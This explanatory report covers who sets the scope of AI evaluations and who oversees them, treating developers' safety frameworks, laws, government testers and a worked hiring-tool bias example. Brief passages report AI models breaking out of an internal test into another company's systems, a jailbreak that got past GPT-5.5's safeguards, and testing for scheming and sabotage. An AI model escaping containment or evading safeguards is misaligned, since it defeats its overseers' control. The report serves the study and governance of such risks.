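# Scoping and governing evaluations of AI tools: who decides what an evaluation covers and who oversees it

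## What an AI evaluation is and who takes part in it

An AI evaluation is a planned effort to gather and judge evidence about what an AI tool does or how an organisation manages the tool's risks. The evidence may come from test questions, experts who try to make the tool misbehave, records of its use, or interviews with the people who built it. The scope of an evaluation is the version, use, setting, people, risks and safeguards that it covers. Every evaluation needs people to set this scope, do the work, pay for it, and decide what the evaluator may see and what the public will learn, and their decisions affect the findings about as much as the tests do.

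### Model, system and application

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that whether an AI model needs an outside check depends on how it is used. In their example, an employer uses the same language model to help staff draft emails and to screen job applicants. Only the screening may call for an outside check. The person who asked for an email can fix a clumsy draft before anyone else reads it, but a wrongly rejected applicant loses the job and may never find out that software was involved.

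The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The system is the model plus the software around it, such as standing instructions, filters on what goes in and out, and connections to search engines or files. The application is the system as used in a particular setting, which here includes one employer's vacancies, the people who apply for them and the recruiters who read the scores. "AI tool" covers all three. Writers define these terms differently. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, use only two, "model" for the component on its own and "system" for the model placed in a context of use.

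Results at one level do not necessarily hold at the next. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that lets it chain many actions together (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Strong controls around a worrying model can also keep the risk low. In the hiring case, a developer's test for hate speech does not show whether the scores favour one group of applicants, or whether recruiters treat a low score as a rejection. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) criticise organisations for often judging AI in high-stakes decisions by fixed test sets, in-house demonstrations or short trials, which reveal little about how the tool performs in the real world.

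### The roles, and who knows what

| Role | What it involves | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model or the system | The company that trained the language model, and the vendor that built a screening product on it |
| Deployer | Puts the tool to use in its own work | The employer |
| Commissioner | Asks for the evaluation and agrees its terms | The vendor, the employer or a public authority |
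| Evaluator | Carries out the evaluation | The vendor's own staff, an auditing firm or university researchers |
| Oversight body | Decides who may act as an evaluator and checks the quality of their work | A public agency or a separate institution, where one exists |
| Affected people | Live with the results | Applicants, and recruiters whose work changes |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot is both developer and deployer, and if it hires a firm to test the chatbot, it is also the commissioner. The oversight role is the least often filled. Kalkar and colleagues want officially recognised evaluators supervised by a separate body, but they acknowledge that many of the institutions their plan needs do not exist yet.

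Developers and deployers each hold information that the other lacks. The developer knows the model's training data, design, version history and safeguards, and the errors found before release. Kalkar and colleagues call this "upstream" information, and they call what the deployer can learn from the tool's use "downstream" information. The latter includes operating logs, complaints, incidents, and how far staff check or override the tool. To judge whether the screening is fair, an evaluator may need to learn from the developer what kind of past decisions went into the training data, and from the employer which applicants the recruiters later rejected.

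Deployers rarely hold the upstream information and often never collect the downstream information. Kalkar and colleagues retell a case from Michigan, where the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data from its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency, which was answerable for the system, failed to supply credible, complete and timely data, and this hampered the audits that followed.

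Reuel and colleagues measured how much developers disclose about their evaluations. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. They scored the reporting on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Scores ran from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because the team searched for third-party work by topic. They included a paper on bias because it evaluated bias, but included a developer's report whether or not it covered bias. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is, so a poor test described in detail can still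 score well.

The same study found that only about 8 per cent of the developers' reports covered data and moderation labour at all, and third parties hardly covered it either. Although outsiders can test a model for bias by questioning it, they cannot find out this way how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or for what pay.

### Internal, invited and uninvited evaluation

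Much of the literature sorts evaluations into first-party (an organisation examines its own product), second-party (an outsider does so under contract) and third-party (the outsider has no such tie). The line between the last two is blurry, as Bogen (2025) notes in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group. In current usage, an evaluation generally counts as third-party if the evaluator neither built the tool nor uses it, even if the evaluator is under contract. Knowing whether the organisation invited the evaluator is then more informative, because an invitation comes with terms.

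In an internal evaluation, staff know the tool, can inspect its workings, and can test it before release, when it is easiest to change. But they depend on their managers for permission to pursue a question or share the answer. Bogen warns that organisations evaluating their own tools may pick the methods most likely to give a favourable result, and cites research finding that companies often fail to act on unfavourable results. Involving outsiders does not always solve these problems. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, worked with large developers on their evaluations but cautioned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

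Invited third parties get at least some access to documents, staff and unreleased products, and in exchange they accept conditions. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software that show how much these conditions vary. Both examined whether a vendor's claims about bias in its product were accurate. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, then released the report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement. The report did not state how much influence HireVue had over the wording of the findings. Pymetrics worked with academic researchers, who published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. The company paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred it from editing or withholding findings except to protect proprietary information, which did not include the findings themselves. Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics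 audit for apparent conflicts of interest. Contract terms therefore seem limited in how far they can settle doubts about an audit's independence, though readers of the pymetrics audit can at least inspect the terms and judge for themselves.

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups do most of the evaluations that companies haven't asked for. The company doesn't limit their questions or edit their conclusions. But they usually see only the public version of a tool, after release, when it may already have done harm, and they may not notice when the developer changes it. They can also draw the wrong conclusion from outputs alone. For example, a screening tool may pass statistical tests for bias and still rely on stereotypes, which only someone who can see its inner workings would discover.

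New York City's law on automated hiring tools has its own definition of an independent auditor, which does not match these categories. An auditor counts as independent only if the auditor took no part in using or developing the tool, has no employment relationship with the tool's vendor, and has no financial or material interest in the organisation under audit.

### New evidence, reviews of evidence, and audits

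Evaluators also differ in what they produce. Buck, a user of the forum LessWrong who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did the same when it evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek. METR analysed evidence, most of it from the developer, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models. A reviewer who relies on the developer's evidence can find flaws in the reasoning but has no way to notice a test result that the developer left out.

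Buck finds it odd that widely cited papers, such as *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat generating facts and writing the overall risk assessment as one activity. The two require different skills, and Buck expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that a risk assessment needs. An expert at breaking into computer systems gains little from working for the same organization as the people who write the assessment. Brundage and colleagues call both activities auditing, but they expect auditors to bring in subcontractors with different skills, so the two sides seem to disagree less about practice than about terminology.

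An audit is narrower than an evaluation. The auditor checks the tool or the organisation against stated requirements and reports whether it meets them. New York City, for instance, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). The value of a pass depends on the requirements. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

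People use "audit", "evaluation", "assessment" and "red-teaming" almost interchangeably, and Bogen argues that this leads them to commission the wrong work. Red-teaming, for example, means attacking a tool on purpose to find its faults, but a commissioner who asks only for "red-teaming" may get either of two exercises. One looks for harms that nobody foresaw, and needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try. The other checks whether a particular safeguard holds, which a few specialists with a fixed protocol will probably do better.

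### From voluntary tests to a mix of arrangements

In 2021 New York City passed an audit rule for hiring tools, with enforcement set to begin in July 2023. Outside evaluation of large general-purpose models, by contrast, began as a voluntary practice. The British government started building a testing team in November 2023, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its first results on four language models from major companies, followed by several pre-release tests in cooperation with developers. The institute thought the science too young for such tests to certify a model as safe. Its American counterpart reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 but did not publish the details, citing commercial sensitivities. At the end of 2025 participation was still voluntary and limited to a few developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier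 AI* (2026) reports that METR piloted the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer, in March 2026. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to admit evaluators under similar arrangements. Also that year, Illinois passed a law that will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028, while California created an official status for evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them.

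### The default arrangement

The large developers hold the data, logs and model access that a serious evaluation needs. As a result, Kalkar and colleagues write, developers still largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Several of these writers work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in making this criticism. But the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), gives a compatible account. It describes risk assessment as a two-stage process run by internal teams, which third parties can complement "where appropriate". The two accounts differ over whether developers' control is a problem.

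Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Those with more access worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and developers' published reports sometimes did not name the evaluators. The evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and, in some cases, for money.

There is a reasonable case for leaving much of the evaluation work to developers. They know their models best, and some of what they know would help criminals or competitors if it got out. Working with developers on these terms, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. The main objection is that the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on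 internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Their data fit that remark, since reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown that developers could do it.

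Kalkar and colleagues also object, on behalf of deployers, that if the large developers set the questions, the evaluation field may become very good at answering those and remain poorly equipped to answer anyone else's. The employer in the hiring case needs to know whether this product, used by these recruiters, treats these applicants fairly. A capability test on the underlying model will not show this, and the employer seldom has the information from the developer that it would need to find out for itself.

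## Who decides whether and what to evaluate

A developer can evaluate its own model whenever it likes and can usually refuse to let outsiders do so. Illinois and the European Union have begun to limit that freedom. Government testers in Britain and the United States mostly need the developer's agreement to test a model. How much each of these bodies can compel depends on a few documents, which are worded more loosely than they first appear.

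### What developers promise

Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe the catastrophic risks they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mention outside evaluators in theirs, but with qualifications. According to the quotations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, external parties evaluate Anthropic's models "as appropriate", OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind includes "external evaluations" in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so an outsider who believes that a model needed an independent evaluation and did not get one can't point to a broken promise.

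Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, latest version July), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, giving its own assessment of the dangers its models pose. If a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted", the company must show an almost complete version to an outside reviewer and ask for public comments. Anthropic and its oversight bodies decide whether both conditions hold. A model is highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, judges that readers of the public version could not tell whether they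 agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold without being required to have it reviewed, although it says it is working towards making reviews a regular practice. The trust is the main safeguard, because it can request a review of any report and must approve the reviewers. The trust gained both powers only in April 2026, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The chief executive and the policy officer still normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check does not cover whether its conclusions about risk were right.

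Developers also choose which risks to test for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous capability, and measures it at each major release, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
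- Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can put it right.

In April 2025 OpenAI tracked the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A hiring tool that turned away qualified applicants for years would fail at least three of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk, because it causes no deaths, employers discriminated long before language models existed, and the harm builds slowly. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, so a risk missing from this list may still get some attention.

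A legal duty to consider a risk does not necessarily lead to a test for it either. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which the company does not track under its own criteria. But OpenAI writes in it that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. OpenAI may be right, since an influence campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how they spread the material. This position also allows the company to list the risk without testing for it before release.

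Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score 54 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The finding that frameworks use vague language still matters, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could probably enforce very little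 of a promise to do outside testing "as appropriate".

Developers do have an argument for making this choice themselves. The Frontier Model Forum thinks companies should bring in outsiders when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to produce useful results. For a model far below any danger threshold, it may be enough for outsiders to check the company's own tests. A model near a threshold might also need outsiders to apply their own methods. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so requiring both kinds of review for every model would leave them less time for each. OpenAI made this kind of choice with gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. Testing whether a criminal could retrain the model into something dangerous required expensive retraining, so OpenAI invited outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

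A company looks hardest for problems where it already expects to find them. In mid-2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do. An outside evaluator might have made the same mistake, but the decision whether to monitor the model would not have depended on one organisation's guess.

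OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it declared its Astra model the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. The framework's 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. So the company had set the threshold, judged that its model crossed it, and begun to rewrite the rules on what should follow. To its credit, it also paused work on Astra and published a finding against its own commercial interest.

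Developers who invite outside assessors often also suggest what to test. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it named four organisations that would examine its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring (OpenAI, 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

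Both companies say they want others to make some of these decisions. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, choose which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge the arguments. It adds that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release. It goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

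### What legislatures require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a developer can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, which requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A developer is exempt from this requirement if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a comparable model that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption could matter a good deal while so few organisations do this work.

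Illinois has no such exception in the audit duty it created in July 2026 with SB 315. Each year from 2028, every large developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) must hire a third party to audit its compliance with one section of the law. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. The audited section requires the developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The developer therefore writes part of what the auditor will check. If its framework commits to outside testing only "as appropriate", it could presumably pass without arranging much.

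The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make audits more frequent and put the federal government in charge of who may do them. Licensed verification organisations would assess very large developers every six months, and the Department of Commerce would oversee the licensing. As of October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced but not passed. They also describe a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also provides for audits twice a year but would override some state AI laws. The public seems to support mandatory standards. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of Americans favoured making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development.

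### What government testers can do

The British and American government institutes can find a problem before a model is released, but a developer has no general obligation to act on what they find. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes an example from April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute judged the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to offer a version to the general public, with safeguards that would make the model refuse dangerous requests from anyone the company had not vetted.

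The institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting past those safeguards. OpenAI said it then fixed the problem, and that external testers in its own programme had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not test the final version properly, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and argued that no developer should make that decision. It also conceded that the new safeguards might well work, and that OpenAI could still catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts. The institute's work evidently helped, since OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. But the institute had no chance to repeat its test and no power to delay the release until it had done so.

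Two months later, in June 2026, the US government took a larger role. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argued that this amounts to licensing in practice. Developers can formally decline to take part, but a government that can pull a model off the market has a good deal of leverage over developers that decline. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration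 was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily tell how it operates.

### Who writes the tests

Whoever decides to test a model for a given danger may leave writing the test to someone else, and the writer determines much of what the results can show. To test whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, for example, the writer has to come up with testable questions, gather material from biologists, decide how hard to push the model for its best performance, and set the scoring rules. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four arrangements for who does this work.

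| Who writes the test | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence from developers, good security, access to classified information | It is expensive and does little to build up expertise outside government |
| A government institute with contractors | Specialist knowledge, with easier oversight and access to classified information | It is expensive, and coordination takes effort |
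| An independent group with a grant | Freedom to experiment, and several groups can check each other's results | Quality control and public accountability are weaker |
| The developer | Deep expertise at low cost | The developer gains from a favourable result, and outsiders see less of the process |

Thurnherr and colleagues would first ask who can write a given test, which depends on expertise, security clearance, money and access to the model. They would then ask which of those candidates is most suitable. If the danger is near and no good test exists, speed matters most. If companies and independent groups both have reasons to go easy on a model, a publicly accountable body should do more of the work. Independent groups can have such reasons because many rely on developers for future business.

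People can easily overestimate the need for secrecy. A test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a laboratory method needs no classified material, so an outside group could write it. For the hiring tool in the earlier example, the same criteria would probably favour an independent group that knows employment law and recruitment over the vendor. The vendor knows the product better, but it would be writing the test that determines whether it can sell the product.

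### Which uses need an outside evaluation

Most AI tools are much less dangerous than a frontier model, and outside evaluation of all of them would waste effort. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers ask whether a particular use needs an evaluation at all, and only then whether an outsider has to carry it out. Sometimes the developer's own tests, or evidence that the tool meets the existing rules of its sector, will do. To decide when they will not, Kalkar and colleagues suggest looking at:

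- how severe the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- how far the tool acts without a person's approval
- how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are
- whether it uses sensitive data
- whether people can contest the decisions it contributes to
- whether existing oversight can assess the tool independently

There are strong reasons for an outside evaluation of a tool that flags suspected benefit fraud. A false alarm could cost a family its income, and the family may not have the means to appeal. The agency may also rely on its vendor for the data it would need to check the tool, as Michigan's unemployment agency did. The case is weaker if a caseworker investigates every flag before anyone loses money, because the tool then has less autonomy, though this depends on whether caseworkers actually overrule it.

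The criteria are not weighted, so they do not show how to compare a small harm to a million people with a grave harm to ten. A legislature can avoid this problem by naming particular uses, as New York City did with hiring. A list of uses is easier to apply and enforce, but it will miss uses nobody had thought of when the law passed. General criteria can cover new uses, but people will have to argue over each one. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria and evaluators only to apply them, so that evaluators do not decide which risks society should care about. An evaluator that could declare more uses risky could also create more work for itself.

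A survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues cite, gives some support for reserving outside evaluation for more serious cases. Respondents found independent verification most useful where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was inadequate. They rated combining it with other mechanisms at least as highly as using it alone.

### Catastrophic risk and common harms

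People who want to put catastrophic risk first worry mainly that some mistakes would leave no chance to learn from them. Stelling and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents. But an AI model that helped someone release an engineered pathogen could do irreversible global damage, and models may gain such abilities before adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI gives a similar reason for setting a high bar for severe harm, saying it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

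Evaluators are also scarce, and only a handful of developers can build models this dangerous, so it makes sense to send the available experts to those developers. Deployers could not do the job. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running in an internal test at OpenAI, so customers would have found no warning in their own records.

Kalkar and colleagues reply that this order of priorities suits the developers and neglects harms that are already common. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The danger would have to be great enough to kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Software that wrongly denied benefits to thousands of families might never reach that threshold.

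They also think that lawmakers have confused whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should inform. In a survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function. Employers like the one in the hiring case, whose questions a test of the underlying model cannot answer, are therefore common.

The charge that developers set this agenda seems partly right. Every American measure on Kalkar and colleagues' list that would require developers to undergo outside evaluation concerns catastrophic risk. Connecticut's scheme covers a wider range of harms, but it is a voluntary pilot. However, OpenAI uses much the same threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in the framework it wrote to comply with Californian law. Legislators have therefore accepted this threshold too, although they may have taken it from the industry.

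The two priorities compete little for staff, because testing whether a model can help with pathogens takes biologists, while testing a hiring tool takes people who understand recruitment. They are more likely to compete for money and legislators' attention. Legislators who have just passed an audit law for catastrophic risk may feel that they have dealt with AI evaluation, and the worry about common harms seems most justified here. That worry is a weaker reason to think that Illinois started in the wrong place, because the strongest models would rank near the top on Kalkar and colleagues' own criteria of severity, reversibility and autonomy.

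## Writing the scope: what is inside the boundary and what is left out

An employer that commissions an evaluation of its hiring software has to decide what the evaluation will cover. The same product can do well or badly depending on which version is tested, whose applications are in the data, and whether the recruiters who read the scores count as part of the tool. These points are best settled in writing before testing begins, because afterwards everyone can see which scope gives the result they want.

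### From a decision to a claim

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that they start with the reason for the evaluation, then define what they will measure, and only then pick a test.

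Suppose the employer must decide in December whether to renew its licence for the screening product. Asking whether the current version puts women through to interview at nearly the same rate as men is more useful than asking whether the tool is fair, which is too vague to help. The employer can answer the first question from its records, and a clear no would probably change the decision.

Even whether a tool "works" needs to be defined. An employer short of applicants will care most about the suitable ones the tool rejects, so the evaluator should measure recall, the share of suitable applicants that the tool lets through. An employer with thousands of applications may care more about precision, the share of applicants let through who are suitable. A tool that lets almost everyone through will score very well on recall but probably badly on precision.

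The kind of claim also determines how to set up the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that outside evaluators usually test into three kinds. The set-ups differ mainly in budget and in what OpenAI calls the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes.

| Claim | Set-up it needs | Risk with a different set-up |
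|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | The best tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The model looks less able than it is |
| Model A does better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance | The difference comes from the set-up |
| The safeguards hold against a certain attacker | The strongest attack that this attacker could realistically mount within a stated budget | The result covers only weaker attackers |

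The budget alone can make a large difference to a model's score. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound, because the model's limit is still unknown.

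Some of OpenAI's advice favours its own products. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding agent, which is reasonable because many users will work that way. It also advises evaluators to push models as hard as a capable user would. This tends to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, but also more capable, which could help sales. The playbook does not settle how to test claims about misalignment.

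Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), proposes building whole evaluations around a company's safety claims. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), outsiders work inside the company and try to verify or falsify those claims. The advantage is that the company commits to something that could turn out to be false. But a company that chooses the claims also chooses the questions, so the scope should probably let the evaluator add some.

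Between the test and the claim there are always assumptions. Evaluators rarely let a model attempt the truly dangerous task, so they use a safer stand-in, and if the model fails at it, they infer that the model could not do the real thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true for that inference to work:

- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
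- A model that fails at the stand-in cannot succeed at the dangerous task by another route.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and argue that without this justification nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. They would also halt development where the justification is inadequate. That proposal is much more contentious, but an evaluator can reject it and still find the list of assumptions useful. In the hiring case, the equivalent assumptions might be that next year's applicants will resemble last year's and that recruiters follow the scores.

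Some evaluators go further and write a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. UK AISI (the British institute) reports that members and companies at a meeting of the international network left open whether every evaluation should have one. A risk model seems most useful when the measurement is far removed from the harm, as with a quiz about virology, and less useful for the employer that counts rejected applicants, which is already measuring something close to the harm.

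### The elements of a scope

Kalkar and colleagues list what an evaluator should record about the boundary of an evaluation. The table below applies their list to the hiring case, with invented details.

| Element | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Whether to renew the licence; women reach interview at no less than 0.8 times the men's rate |
| Version and components | Version 4.2 of the screening product, the language model underneath, the employer's standing instructions and its cut-off score |
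| Permitted and excluded uses | Ranking applicants for office and warehouse jobs; no use for promotions or dismissals |
| Users and affected people | Six recruiters, who can overrule the score; all applicants from the past year |
| Data and connected tools | Application forms, CVs and the applicant database |
| Safeguards | A recruiter's second reading of every tenth rejected application |
| Exclusions | Interviews and job offers, so the findings will not show who gets hired; disability, on which the employer has no data, so there will be no finding about it |

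The last row matters most to anyone who relies on the result. If the scope says only that disability was excluded, readers may wonder whether the evaluator looked into it and found nothing to worry about. Stating the consequence next to each exclusion removes that doubt. It also makes the commissioner consider early whether the exclusions matter. If an employer is mainly concerned with who gets hired, an evaluation that stops at the interview list will not help much with the decision, and it would be better to find that out before paying for it.

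The scope should specify the components as carefully as the people. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes how one weakness changes as developers build on a model. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous version may pay out the wrong refund. The evaluator should therefore access the tool as its users do, with the same filters, connected tools and memory of earlier conversations, but in an isolated copy so that the tests don't issue real refunds.

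Such a test is realistic but hard to compare with tests of other products. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an unsolved problem in testing whole systems. A commissioner choosing between two vendors may want to give up some realism and test both products on the same set of applications, but one that has already bought a product gains little from a comparison.

### How the boundary changes the answer

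Evaluators can agree on every figure and still reach opposite findings. A common measure for hiring tools is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. A ratio below 0.8 serves as a warning line. In this made-up example, two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.0 |
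| Employer B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0.6 |
| Both together | 540 of 1,200 (45%) | 474 of 1,100 (43.1%) | 0.96 |

Employer A has 1,900 of the 2,300 applicants, so its figures largely determine the total. An evaluator whose scope was "all customers of the product" would correctly report a ratio of 0.96, well above the line. Readers of that report would not know that a woman applying to Employer B has only 60 per cent of a man's chance of selection.

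The pooled figure does describe the tool's customers as a whole. But Employer B is deciding whether to keep the tool for its own vacancies, so it needs its own ratio. The vendor needs to know whether any of its customers has a problem, so it needs a ratio for each of them. (Whether chance could explain a gap between 24 and 40 selections is a question of sample size.)

Pooling can also create an apparent problem. Suppose Employer C selects half of its applicants (400 of 800 men and 100 of 200 women), while Employer D selects a tenth (20 of 200 men and 80 of 800 women). Each has a ratio of 1.0. Together they select 42 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.43. The gap arises only because a larger share of the women than of the men applied to Employer D, which had fewer places.

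The evaluator could keep dividing Employer B's applicants by site, job or month, and each split might reveal a gap or remove one. But the ratios vary more by chance as the groups get smaller. A sensible place to stop is the level at which somebody can act. If managers at Employer B set a separate cut-off score for each type of job, the evaluator should calculate a ratio for each type of job. If one cut-off applies to the whole company, the evaluator should calculate the company-wide ratio first, and differences between jobs may help to explain it.

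### The plan recorded before testing

In this example, an evaluator who waited for the data before drawing the boundary could pick 0.96 or 0.6. A plan with a date on it makes that harder to do unnoticed. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record, before any testing:

- the question, the version of the system and its intended use
- the people whom the tool affects
- the methods, and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion
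- the information the evaluator will need, and where, how and for how long the evaluator can see it

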